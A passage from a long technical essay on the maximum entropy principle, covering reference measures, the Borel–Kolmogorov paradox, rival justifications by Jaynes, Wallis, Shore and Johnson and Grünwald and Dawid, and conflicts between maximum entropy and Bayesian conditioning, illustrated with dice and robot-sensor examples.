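On the whole real line, shifting the origin should make no difference, so the measure is again constant. But the line is infinitely long, so no constant makes the total probability one. "Complete ignorance" of a position on the line is therefore not a belief state. Jaynes has two replies. The first is that the symmetry is an idealisation. Moving a problem from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula changes it, so the measure applies only over some finite range. The second, which Jaynes prefers, is that the measure is an input to maximum entropy, which the constraints turn into a belief, and was never meant to be a belief itself.

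The second reply works for a Gaussian, where any known mean and variance give a proper distribution. It fails for a scale σ whose mean and variance are known. Under Jaynes's measure, the density would be proportional to (1/σ) exp(λ₁σ + λ₂σ²). Its integral is infinite near zero whatever the multipliers are, so no maximum-entropy distribution exists, even though the constraints are reasonable.

Other problems have too few symmetries to determine the measure. If a learner accepts changes of scale but not shifts of location, the measure on a location μ and scale σ is k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function. Jaynes limits his claim for the method to problems that suggest a definite set of transformations, and a neural network's weights mostly do not suggest one. Swaps of hidden units are symmetries, but there are only finitely many of them, and they leave the measure on the weights almost entirely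 undetermined.

### Scales and network weights

Programmers usually choose the measure without noticing, when they choose which number to store. Suppose a robot's belief about the scale σ of its sensor errors has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the robot stores σ as a Gaussian, a negative scale, which is impossible, has a probability of 2.3 per cent, and a scale above 3 has a probability of 0.003 per cent. If it stores ln σ as a Gaussian, with the same mean and standard deviation for σ, negative scales have zero probability and a scale above 3 has a probability of 0.5 per cent, about 160 times as high. A robot that must decide whether to rely on its laser will behave differently in the two cases.

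Something similar happens between a network's weights and the function it computes. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and then w₂. If the belief about each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the product w₁w₂ also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is far from Gaussian. Its density is infinite at zero, and the product falls more than four standard deviations from zero with probability 0.65 per cent, about a hundred times the Gaussian figure. Maximum entropy over the weights is therefore a different assumption from maximum entropy over functions. The same question arises when regularisation penalises distance between parameter values.

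### Exact observations on curved spaces

Even after the reference measure is fixed, the ambiguity can return when the learner conditions on an exact value of a continuous quantity, because that event has probability zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner finds out that they are equal. If the learner writes this as x₁ − x₂ = 0, the textbook formula gives a density for x₁ proportional to exp(−x₁²), which is highest at 0. If the learner writes it as x₁/x₂ = 1, the same formula gives a density proportional to |x₁| exp(−x₁²), which is zero at 0. This is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*. The densities differ because the formula treats an exact value as the limit of a small margin of error. A small margin on the difference is a strip of even width around the line x₁ = x₂, while a small margin on the ratio is a wedge that widens away from the origin.

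Trésor and Lukashchuk, in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, make the shape of the margin an explicit part of the model. The modeller specifies a starting belief and a distance between points. The learner then takes the belief with the least relative entropy from the starting belief, among those whose average squared distance from the observed set is below a small bound. The solution is the starting belief multiplied by exp(−a d²) and normalised, where d is the distance from the set and a is a multiplier. As the bound shrinks to zero, a grows and the belief concentrates on the set. When this limit exists, the distance and the starting belief determine it uniquely, and it agrees with ordinary conditioning on events of positive probability.

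Their main illustration is an object on a globe, with a uniform starting belief over the surface. The learner then finds out which meridian the object is on. If distances are measured along the Earth's surface, the new belief is uniform along the meridian, and the object is within 30° of the equator with probability 1/3. If distances are measured on a flat map of latitude and longitude, the new belief is denser near the equator, and the probability is 1/2.

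To show that the choice has consequences, Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated a robotics problem, estimating an object's orientation. The orientation is described by yaw, the compass direction in which the object points; pitch, its tilt above the horizontal; and roll, its spin around its own axis. In each trial, they drew a true orientation uniformly from all rotations, and a sensor reported it with random error. A second instrument accepted the trial only if the yaw was within 0.29° of a target. In one version, this instrument measured an angle in space, as a camera might. In the other, it compared yaw readings directly, as a dial on a vertical axle might.

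The camera accepts many steep objects that the dial rejects, because a tiny movement in space can greatly change the yaw of an object that points almost straight up. The pitch is more than 60° from the horizontal in about 33 per cent of the trials accepted with the camera and 13 per cent of those accepted with the dial.

Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated the task of giving an interval with a 90 per cent probability of containing the true pitch. They ran 2,000 trials at each of seven noise levels, from 3° to 150°, and analysed every trial with both distances. The intervals had the right coverage when the distance in the analysis matched the instrument. With the other distance, the coverage was off by an amount that grew with the sensor noise. At low noise the two analyses agreed, because a small patch of a curved space is nearly flat. Changing the tolerance to 0.1° or 1° made no noticeable difference.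 The matching analysis was bound to do well, since the simulation built in one distance or the other, but the experiment also indicates that a mismatch matters when the sensor readings are too noisy to outweigh it.

The right distance for real instruments is often disputed. Trésor and Lukashchuk also tested their method on old volcanic rocks that record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Geologists disagree about how these measurements scatter. Distances that accounted for the curvature of the sphere predicted held-out measurements better than the flat formula at 7 of 11 sites, but the average gain in log probability was only 0.023. Fitting the distance to the data helped at the two sites with widely scattered measurements and made little difference at the other nine. Data can therefore help to choose a distance, but eleven sites are too few to show how often this is worth the effort.

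## Jaynes's justification and the later derivations

Suppose everyone agrees on the constraints and the reference measure. Someone still has to choose which quantity to maximise, because entropy is not the only measure of how spread out a belief is. Another is 1 − Σ p(x)², the probability that two independent draws from the belief differ. Like entropy, it is zero for a certain belief and largest for a uniform one. For Jaynes's die with an average of 4.5 spots, maximising it gives probabilities that rise in a straight line, while entropy gives an exponential curve:

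| Quantity maximised | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |
| 1 − Σ p² | .024 | .081 | .138 | .195 | .252 | .310 |

Both rows are based on the same information, and each is the most spread-out belief by its own measure. But the probability of a one is less than half as large in the second row as in the first. Between 1957 and 2004, several people argued for the first row from very different premises.

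### Shannon's conditions

Jaynes's original argument relies on a theorem from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory. Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes was struck that its applications went well beyond thermodynamics.

Shannon imposed three conditions on any measure of uncertainty. A small change in the probabilities should change the measure only slightly. When all possibilities are equally likely, uncertainty should increase with the number of possibilities. And when uncertainty is resolved in two stages, the total should equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty left for the second.

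The robot that gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to cells 2, 3 and 4 illustrates the third condition. It can first find out whether it is in cell 2, and the entropy of that question is 0.611 nats. With probability 0.3 it is not in cell 2, and cells 3 and 4 then have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of 0.637 nats. The total is 0.611 + 0.3 × 0.637 = 0.802 nats, the entropy of the original belief. Shannon proved that only −Σ p ln p and its multiples meet all three conditions.

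Jaynes argued that if entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, then a belief with less entropy than the facts allow contains information that the facts did not supply. Only the maximum-entropy belief avoids this, so a reasoner who wants to assume nothing extra should adopt it.

The theorem is correct, but a critic can reject the third condition. The measure 1 − Σ p² obeys a similar rule in which the weight on the second stage is 0.3² instead of 0.3, since 0.42 + 0.09 × 0.444 = 0.46. The plain average, with weight 0.3, seems more natural and is why entropy is useful for measuring message length, but it is less clear whether beliefs must follow it.

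The step about honesty has a bigger gap. In statistics, a biased method is one whose errors lean in a particular direction. Here "least biased" just means "has the most entropy", so it cannot be a reason to want the most entropy. The maximum-entropy belief is also more specific than the facts. If the robot knows only that it is in cell 2, 3 or 4 and that its expected cell number is 2.4, the probability of cell 4 could be anything from 0 to 0.2, but the maximum-entropy belief sets it at 0.082. A reasoner who wanted to add nothing to the facts could report the whole range.

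Jaynes wanted a single answer because two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Two people who both report the range meet that requirement too, though they may find it harder to make decisions. To people who preferred another measure, Jaynes replied that any rival would have to match entropy's other useful properties, above all its connection with frequencies, which he thought impossible.

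### Counting grains of probability

Jaynes credited Graham Wallis with a second argument, suggested to him in 1962, that makes no reference to uncertainty. Someone divides the total probability into N equal grains and throws them at random into boxes of equal size, one for each possibility. If the result violates the constraints, they empty the boxes and start again. The belief to adopt is the one this procedure is most likely to produce.

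With ten grains, the robot's three cells and an expected cell number of 2.4, only three results are acceptable:

| Grains in cells 2, 3 and 4 | Ways to throw them |
|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | 210 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 360 |
| 8, 0, 2 | 45 |

The number of ways to get n₁, n₂, … grains in the boxes is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! …)

For large numbers, Stirling's formula says that ln n! is approximately n ln n − n. Substituting it, and writing pᵢ for nᵢ/N, gives

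ln W ≈ N ln N − N − Σ (nᵢ ln nᵢ − nᵢ) = −Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ/N) = N × (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

As the grains get finer, maximising the number of ways to get a distribution becomes the same as maximising its entropy. With 1,000 grains, there are about 160 times as many ways to get counts of 682, 236 and 82 as to get counts of 700, 200 and 100.

Making the boxes equal in size again assumes a uniform reference measure. If box i instead catches a grain with probability rᵢ, the same calculation gives −D(p‖r) in place of the entropy. The argument therefore supports minimising relative entropy from whatever reference the boxes represent, but it does not determine the box sizes.

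A critic can also ask why throwing grains is the right way to be neutral between beliefs. Suppose the robot treats every distribution with the right average as equally plausible. The probability of cell 4 is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so its average is 0.1. The robot's average belief is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which is not the maximum-entropy belief. A defender of Wallis can correctly reply that "equally plausible" depends on the coordinate in which one spreads the plausibility, as it did for the crate, but that leaves two procedures with equal claims to neutrality. Throwing very many grains amounts to an extremely strong prior opinion that the probabilities are nearly equal, and only the constraint can move that opinion.

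### Nearly all the sequences

The same formula counts sequences of real events. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes counts the possible records of N trials that have given frequencies. If two sets of frequencies have entropies H and H′, there are about exp[N(H − H′)] times as many records with the first as with the second. Suppose 1,000 rolls of a die average 4.5. About 50 million times as many records have the counts 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347 for faces one to six as have the straight-line counts 24, 81, 138, 195, 252 and 310.

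Jaynes later worked out how closely the records cluster. *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (Jaynes, 1989), written in 1979, describes how he found the result by accident. While rechecking a computer program on Rudolph Wolf's records of dice rolls, he noticed that N times the shortfall in entropy was always half of chi-squared, the standard statistic for how far observed counts are from expected ones.

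The reason is that near its maximum entropy falls off like a parabola in every direction that the constraints allow. The number of records is roughly exp(N × entropy), so it falls off like a Gaussian in each of these directions. A die has six frequencies. They must add up to one and give the right average, which leaves four free directions. Twice N times the shortfall is therefore a sum of four squared standard Gaussians, which is a chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom. In this case the fraction of records whose entropy falls short by more than δ has a simple formula:

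(1 + Nδ) exp(−Nδ)

About 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences of N = 1,000 die rolls average exactly 4.5. In 95 per cent of them, the entropy of the frequencies is within δ = 0.0047 nats of the maximum, 1.614 nats. Most have about 347 sixes, give or take 10. The *entropy concentration theorem* describes this clustering near the maximum.

Jaynes's version is a statement about limits and assumes that the constraints hold exactly. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, replaced the limits with explicit sample sizes and allowed some tolerance. They needed the tolerance because frequencies are fractions with denominator N. If two frequencies must add up to 1/137, for example, no record can comply unless N is a multiple of 137. They also show the concentration with only five balls and three bins. Of the 243 ways to place the balls, 150 (62 per cent) produce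 one of the six sets of frequencies nearest to an even split.

### A shortcut for conditioning

Counting sequences turns into a claim about probability if all the sequences are equally likely, as they are for a fair die. Suppose several people each roll a fair die, and we learn only that the total is 4.5 times the number of dice. The probabilities for any one die then follow from ordinary conditioning:

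| Dice rolled | Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | .250 | .250 | .250 | .250 |
| 4 | 18 | .038 | .075 | .125 | .188 | .263 | .313 |
| 10 | 45 | .047 | .077 | .119 | .176 | .247 | .334 |
| Limit | | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |

The last row is the maximum-entropy belief. By the *conditional limit theorem*, this always happens under mild conditions. If we condition independent draws from a distribution r on their average, then as the number of draws grows, the distribution of a single draw approaches whichever distribution with that average is closest to r in relative entropy. Oikonomou and Grünwald note that their bounds are a precise version of this theorem for a uniform r.

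Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, reaches the same result through Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that N draws from r have frequencies close to q shrinks roughly as exp[−N D(q‖r)]. He concludes that maximum entropy is "a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances" and has nothing to do with inductive logic. The special circumstances are a large sample, a uniform source and no information except the averages.

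On this reading the loaded die is an awkward example. The probability that a fair die averages exactly 4.5 over 1,000 rolls is less than one in 10⁷⁹, so anyone who sees that average should conclude that the die is loaded. But the possible sequences of rolls from a loaded die are not equally likely, so the calculation that gave the last row of the table does not apply.

Jaynes would say that the equal weights describe what we know about the sequences and make no claim about the die. If the analysis includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment, he guarantees that the maximum-entropy frequencies are by far the most likely to appear. He imagines a Mr A, who knows some averages, and a Mr B, who knows one more. Suppose Mr A knows that the rolls average 4.5, and Mr B also knows that the squares average 20.5, which means that every roll was a four or a five. Mr B counts only about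 10²⁹⁹ possible sequences, and none of them is among the sequences that make up Mr A's "nearly all". This defence is consistent, but "overwhelmingly likely" then means likely if no other constraint is operating, and a loaded die is a clear case of another constraint operating.

### Consistency between different routes

John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different approach in 1980. They did not try to define uncertainty. They asked which rules for turning constraints into beliefs give the same answer when someone works through the same problem in two ways. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five requirements for discrete possibilities:

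- There is only one answer.
- Relabelling the possibilities makes no difference.
- Working with separate groups of possibilities, such as the two halves of the corridor, gives the same result as working with the whole list.
- When separate facts concern separate systems, it makes no difference whether one treats the systems one at a time or together.
- With no information, the answer is uniform.

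Shore and Johnson concluded that maximising entropy, or minimising relative entropy if there is a prior weighting, is the only rule that meets their requirements. Their argument is appealing because it does not depend on a definition of uncertainty, and each requirement looks hard to reject.

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, a critique that first appeared in 1995, objects that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions. He shows that maximising a Rényi entropy also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel explain which requirement does which work. The first three force the rule to maximise a sum of some function of each probability, the fourth narrows the function to a power, and the fifth requires the power q to be positive. What remains is

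maximise (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), for any q > 0

Ordinary entropy is the case q → 1, and the straight-line die is the case q = 2. To single out q = 1, Shore and Johnson assumed something stronger than the fourth requirement as worded. They assumed that if the facts give no information about a connection between two systems, the joint belief must make them independent. Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about a correlation is different from knowing that there is none.

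Their objection is fair, but the alternatives behave oddly. Suppose a robot knows that a door is open with probability 0.7 and that a lift is working with probability 0.7, and knows nothing to connect them:

| Rule | Both | Door only | Lift only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise entropy | .49 | .21 | .21 | .09 |
| Maximise 1 − Σ p² | .45 | .25 | .25 | .05 |

Under the second rule, seeing that the door is open lowers the probability that the lift is working from 0.70 to 0.64, and seeing that the door is closed raises the probability to 0.83. The robot had no reason to expect a connection between the door and the lift, let alone one in this direction.

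The Student-t beliefs that come from Rényi entropy have a related problem. With q = 2/3 and a known mean and variance, a robot that considers one number gets a Student-t with ν = 5 degrees of freedom. If it also considers an unrelated number of known mean and variance, the joint maximiser is a two-dimensional Student-t with ν = 4. Considering the second number therefore raises the probability that the first lies more than four standard deviations from its mean from 0.36 to 0.48 per cent. This does not happen if the robot knows that the two numbers are independent, because the Rényi entropy of independent quantities is the sum of their separate entropies. But a rule that needs this extra information fails the fourth requirement on its most natural reading.

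Defenders of other entropies mostly have strongly correlated physical systems in mind. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) argue that assuming independence implies that the effective number of configurations multiplies when systems combine, and so grows exponentially with system size. They recommend the wider family of entropies when that number grows more slowly or more quickly.

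Jizba and Korbel give an example with two quantum bits, where the only known fact is the average of a joint measurement. When this average is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximising ordinary entropy gives an entangled state, even though an unentangled state fits equally well. Choosing q of 2 or more avoids this. The example shows that maximising ordinary entropy can produce a correlation that the data do not require, but it is weaker evidence against the independence assumption, since a joint measurement is not a separate fact about each bit.

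*Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"*, a 2015 defence of the axioms, maintains that ordinary entropy is the least-biased choice and that the alternatives introduce biases. The door and lift examples support that defence. If a learner knows about a correlation, it can add the correlation as a constraint or build it into the reference measure. Choosing q = 2 instead adds a particular correlation to every problem, whether or not the learner knows of one.

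The consistency argument therefore justifies the Gaussian only for someone who accepts independence as the default. Without that assumption, a known mean and variance are equally compatible with a Student-t distribution. Shalizi's comment on similar axioms by the mathematician Imre Csiszár applies to these axioms too. The theorems identify which methods obey the axioms, but none of them shows that the resulting inferences will be accurate.

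### The best worst case

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid's 2004 paper, *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster announces a distribution, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. The forecaster tries to minimize the average log-loss in the worst case.

When the mean and variance are known, the Gaussian forecast p\* has the smallest worst-case average log-loss. Its average loss is its own entropy, H(p\*), whatever distribution the opponent picks, because the loss varies linearly with the squared distance from the mean, and the average of that squared distance is the known variance. If the forecaster announces any other distribution q, the opponent can pick the Gaussian as the truth, and the average loss is then H(p\*) + D(p\*‖q), which is more than H(p\*).

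A comparison with a Laplace forecast of the same variance shows what we give up to get the guarantee. All the true distributions below have mean 0 and variance 1.

| True distribution | Average log-loss of Gaussian forecast | Average log-loss of Laplace forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.419 | 1.475 |
| Laplace | 1.419 | 1.347 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.419 | 1.386 |
| Uniform | 1.419 | 1.571 |
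| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1.419 | 1.761 |

The Gaussian forecaster's loss is always 1.419 nats. If heavy tails are likely, the Laplace forecast is better. Only someone with no idea which rows are likely has a good reason to guard against the last one.

The same proof works for every exponential family, because the log of the density is a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained functions, and the constraints fix the average of that sum. For example, a von Mises forecast with R = 0.8 has an average log-loss of 1.02 nats under every distribution of headings with the same average arrow, including one with several peaks.

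The argument depends on the choice of log-loss, which charges a forecaster heavily for giving a small probability to something that happens. The *Brier score* instead adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0. For the die that averages 4.5, the best forecast in the worst case depends on the score:

| Forecast | Worst average log-loss | Worst average Brier score |
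|---|---|---|
| Exponential (maximum entropy) | 1.614 | 0.823 |
| Straight line (maximum 1 − Σ p²) | 1.942 | 0.776 |

Grünwald and Dawid's general result handles both cases. Every loss has its own generalised entropy, which is the smallest average loss that a forecaster who knows the true distribution can achieve. For log-loss it is ordinary entropy, and for the Brier score it is 1 − Σ p². Under regularity conditions, the forecast with the smallest worst-case average loss is the distribution that maximises the generalised entropy for that loss. The second row of the table that opened this section is therefore the right answer for a forecaster judged by the Brier score.

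If the forecaster has to give a single number and is scored by squared error, the best guess is the mean and the generalised entropy is the variance. All distributions that satisfy a constraint on the mean and variance then have the same generalised entropy, so maximising it gives no reason to prefer a Gaussian.

A worst-case guarantee for log-loss also doesn't protect other decisions that use the same belief. Suppose a robot stops four standard deviations short of a wall. A Gaussian belief puts the chance of an error at least that large at 0.006 per cent. But with the same mean and variance, the error could be exactly four standard deviations in size with probability 6.25 per cent, and zero otherwise. The Gaussian's average log-loss in that case is still 1.419. If such errors are equally likely in both directions, the robot hits the wall about 1,000 times as often as the Gaussian predicts.

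The guarantee does not hold if the constraints are false, and Gaussian forecasts are then unusually vulnerable. If the robot's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, but its Gaussian forecast has a standard deviation of 1, its average log-loss is 5.42 nats, compared with 3.73 for a Laplace forecast that also has a standard deviation of 1.

### When the learner has the data

Most of these arguments assume that a few averages are the only information available. A learner that has seen 1,000 die rolls knows more than that, and if every roll was a four or a five, it can tell that the maximum-entropy belief is wrong. Shannon's conditions, Wallis's grain argument and the consistency axioms cover how to treat a given set of constraints, but not whether a learner should reduce its data to them.

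The counting results apply to a roll from the group whose average we know, but a learner usually wants to predict the next roll. If all sequences of rolls are equally probable, past rolls carry no information about the next one, and the probability of a six remains 1/6. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses the "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's textbook as a warning about this. The robot gives equal probability to every sequence of N two-way outcomes, so its probability for the next outcome stays at one half whatever it has seen.

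To learn from rolls of a die, a learner needs a model that treats them as evidence about something that persists, such as the die's loading. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, shows that the maximum-entropy method then approximates two particular kinds of Bayesian calculation. One starts from beliefs that don't depend on the order of the rolls, and the other assumes that only certain averages matter for prediction. In both cases the justification comes from the model, and maximising entropy shortens the calculation.

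Only the worst-case argument applies directly to a learner with its own data, because it makes no claim about how the data arose or what else the learner knows. It requires only that the averages will hold for future observations and that forecasts are judged by log-loss. If the distribution of a robot's laser errors is likely to change shape from building to building, but its mean and variance should stay the same, there is a good reason to forecast the errors with a Gaussian. If the shape should stay the same too, the robot can usually do better by learning it from its readings.

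## Constraints taken from data, and the conflict with Bayesian updating

Every argument for maximum entropy starts from a constraint. For Jaynes's die, the constraint is that the next roll has an expected value of 4.5. This expected value is part of a belief about a future roll, so nobody can observe it. It is taken from the average of past rolls, which was 4.5. The *constraint rule* is the step from the observed average to the expected value, and the usual rule sets them equal.

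Jaynes introduced the step from data to constraint with the words "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint" (quoted in van Enk, 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*). Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argues that Jaynes's justification for this interpretation is unsatisfactory. There are several other ways to build a constraint from data, and Uffink argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on which one is chosen.

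### Two rolls or twenty thousand

An average of 4.5 over two rolls is weak evidence that a die is biased, since a fair die produces it one time in nine. Over 20,000 rolls, the probability that a fair die averages 4.5 is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The usual maximum-entropy rule ignores the number of rolls, so it assigns a six a probability of 0.347 in both cases.

Another rule allows the expected value to lie anywhere within two standard errors of the average. (The standard error is the typical gap between a sample's average and the true mean. For a fair die, it is 1.71 divided by the square root of the number of rolls.) Maximum entropy then gives the permitted value nearest to 3.5. A learner could instead condition on the rolls, starting with a uniform prior over the six *chances*, the long-run frequencies of the faces. If N rolls have averaged 4.5, its expected value for the next roll is (21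 + 4.5N)/(6 + N).

| Rolls averaging 4.5 | Usual rule | Two-standard-error rule | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 4.50 | 3.74 | 4.27 |
| 20,000 | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.50 |

The same problem affects Gaussian beliefs. Suppose a robot standing still has taken two readings of its position, 3.0 and 3.2 metres. The usual rule sets the mean to 3.1 metres and the variance to the average squared deviation, which gives a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Under this Gaussian, the next reading has a 0.27 per cent probability of being more than 30 centimetres from 3.1 metres. A learner with a Gaussian model of the readings and a standard vague prior on the mean and variance would instead condition on the two readings. Its belief about the next reading would be a Cauchy distribution, which gives the same event a probability of one third. After a thousand readings with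 the same spread, the two probabilities would be 0.27 and 0.28 per cent.

Jaynes defended the usual rule by pointing out that maximum likelihood gives the same multiplier. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, a generally friendly account of the method, replies that this leaves out the learner's prior on the multiplier. If p(λ) is that prior, the most probable value of λ after N observations satisfies

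expected value = observed average + (1/N) × d ln p(λ)/dλ

The last term disappears only when N is large. Suppose the learner is fairly confident that the die is close to fair, and its prior on λ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the rolls average 4.5, the expected value is 3.56 after 2 rolls, 3.87 after 20 and 4.50 after 20,000. Caticha adds that the formula applies only if the learner has some reason to think that the average number of spots is the relevant fact. He therefore calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong".

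Defenders of maximum entropy accept part of this criticism. *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2015) lists inaccurate constraints as an open problem. Relaxing the constraints helps when they all come from one sample, but different constraints can rest on different amounts of data. For example, the average number of spots might come from a thousand rolls of a die, while the probability that a roll of three or more is a six can come only from the rolls of three or more.

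### What an average leaves open

With 20,000 rolls, all three rules nearly agree about the expected value, but the probabilities of the individual faces can still differ. Van Enk compares Jaynes's answer with two others. In one, the learner maximises the entropy of a belief about the chances of the six faces, relative to a uniform reference measure, given an expected value of 4.5. In the other, the learner starts with a uniform prior over the chances and conditions on a very long run that averaged 4.5. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how uncertain the learner is about each chance.

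| Face | Jaynes's answer | Maximum entropy over chances | Conditioning on a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .054 | .068 ± .069 | .062 ± .050 |
| 2 | .079 | .083 ± .083 | .078 ± .062 |
| 3 | .114 | .106 ± .103 | .103 ± .083 |
| 4 | .165 | .145 ± .133 | .153 ± .125 |
| 5 | .240 | .218 ± .176 | .262 ± .146 |
| 6 | .347 | .380 ± .214 | .342 ± .196 |

The standard deviations in the last column stay large however long the run is, because the learner knows only the average roll. A die that averages 4.5 could have any probability of rolling a six from 0 to 0.7. Van Enk thinks it is rather futile to argue over whether that probability should be 34.7, 38 or 34.2 per cent when the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points.

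The standard deviation matters for a bet on two rolls but not for a bet on one. The probability of two sixes in a row is the average of the squared chance, which is 0.342² + 0.196² = 0.155 in the last column. Treating the rolls as independent and using Jaynes's probability gives 0.347² = 0.120. Jaynes acknowledged that the maximum-entropy solution covers a single toss and cannot supply the joint probability. This is a serious limitation for a learning system, which usually makes many predictions about the same source.

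Conditioning also gives a surprising answer when the long run averaged 3.5. Jaynes's method gives each face a probability of one sixth, but conditioning gives .141 for a one or a six, .166 for a two or a five, and .193 for a three or a four. The middle faces are more probable even though the learner began with no preference between the faces and the average matches that of a fair die. A one cannot have a chance above 0.5 if the average is 3.5, but a three can have a chance of up to 0.83.

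### The die from the novelty shop

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, make the same point with a three-sided die. Someone buys it at a novelty shop, so there is no reason to think it is fair or to expect a particular bias. A friend rolls it many times and reports only that the average was 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one third. Neapolitan and Jiang instead treat all the sets of chances that fit the average as equally probable. The chance of a two could be anything from 0 to 1, and the chances of a one and a three must be equal. Averaging over these sets gives probabilities of 1/4 for a one, 1/2 for a two and 1/4 for a three. They find this intuitive, because the information gives some reason to bet on a two.

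*On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* replies to their paper with a counting argument. In 1,000 rolls, more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences have equal numbers of each face as have proportions of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On this view, the evidence does not support the strong assumption that all sets of chances are equally probable.

The counting is right, but like Jaynes's, it relies on all sequences of rolls being equally probable. That is true only if the die is fair, which is what was in question.

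The reply also objects to a calculation in which Neapolitan and Jiang reach 1/2 by conditioning, treating all sets of counts that fit the average as equally probable. It holds that this assumption is incompatible with a very long run, because the frequencies must settle down to the true chances. The objection fails because the learner does not know the true chances. If its prior over them is uniform, every possible set of counts is equally probable, however long the run.

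The two answers correspond to different prior opinions. Neapolitan and Jiang describe prior opinion by a number a, roughly the number of times the learner's experience is equivalent to having seen each face. They suggest a = 1 for the novelty shop, which is a uniform prior, and would use a = 50 for a normal die from a reputable seller. After a very long run averaging 2, the probability of a two is a/(3a − 1):

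| Prior experience a | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a two | .500 | .400 | .345 | .336 |

Neapolitan and Jiang conclude that maximum entropy is reasonable for the die from the reputable seller and that their own answer is better for the novelty die. This seems right, and it means that the average alone does not determine the belief, which also depends on an opinion about where the die came from. Rolling the die more often does not help if the friend still reports only the average.

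### Maximum entropy as an approximation

Porta Mana works out which prior opinion leads to Jaynes's answer in general. The learner treats the order of the rolls as irrelevant and has a prior over the six chances proportional to

exp(L × entropy of the chances)

where L sets how strongly the learner expects the die to be nearly fair. If L is large, and the number of rolls N is much larger still, conditioning on the average gives the maximum-entropy belief. The data are strong enough to rule out every set of chances with the wrong average, and the prior then picks the one with the most entropy from those that remain. If instead L is much larger than N, the learner practically ignores the data and stays with equal probabilities. If L is zero, the prior is uniform and the result is van Enk's last column.

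A strong belief that the die is fair does not by itself lead to maximum entropy. Porta Mana mentions another prior, which follows if the learner thinks that only the past frequency of sixes matters for predicting a six, and likewise for the other faces. With a strong prior of this kind, the learner maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the entropy. After a very long run averaging 4.5, this gives .071 for a one and .392 for a six, compared with .054 and .347 from maximum entropy. Both priors favour a nearly fair die, but they differ on how a die is likely to be unfair.

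With few rolls, it matters which roll the probabilities are about. If two rolls have averaged 4.5, neither can have been a one or a two, because the other would have to be at least seven. The maximum-entropy belief gives those faces a total probability of 13 per cent, which should be zero for either of the two rolls and is probably too low for a third. For the third roll, a uniform prior over the chances gives 25 per cent, and a learner who strongly expected a fair die would give nearly 33. The maximum-entropy belief can therefore have less entropy than the belief reached by conditioning on the two rolls, which does not force the expected value of the next roll to be 4.5. Porta Mana adds that the approximation is meaningless if there are many more possible outcomes than observations, which is common in machine learning.

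In Porta Mana's second model, where only one average matters for prediction, the learner has to ignore any second average from the same rolls, such as the average square. Similarly, a learner committed to the Gaussian family will update its mean and variance, but its predictions will stay symmetric however skewed the data are. Porta Mana prefers the first model, where a second average does change the predictions, and concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all".

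### A fact that arrives later

So far, conditioning has been an alternative way to use an average. A second conflict arises when a learner already has a maximum-entropy belief and then learns something new. Seidenfeld's 1986 paper, which also showed that splitting possibilities changes the maximum-entropy answer, has a simple example. A learner's constraint is that a die has an expected value of 3.5, so each face has a probability of one sixth. The die lands out of sight, and someone reports that the number is odd. Conditioning gives one third each to 1, 3 and 5. If the learner instead maximises entropy over the odd faces and keeps the constraint, the answer is different:

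| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| Maximum entropy with expected value 3.5 | .216 | .318 | .466 |

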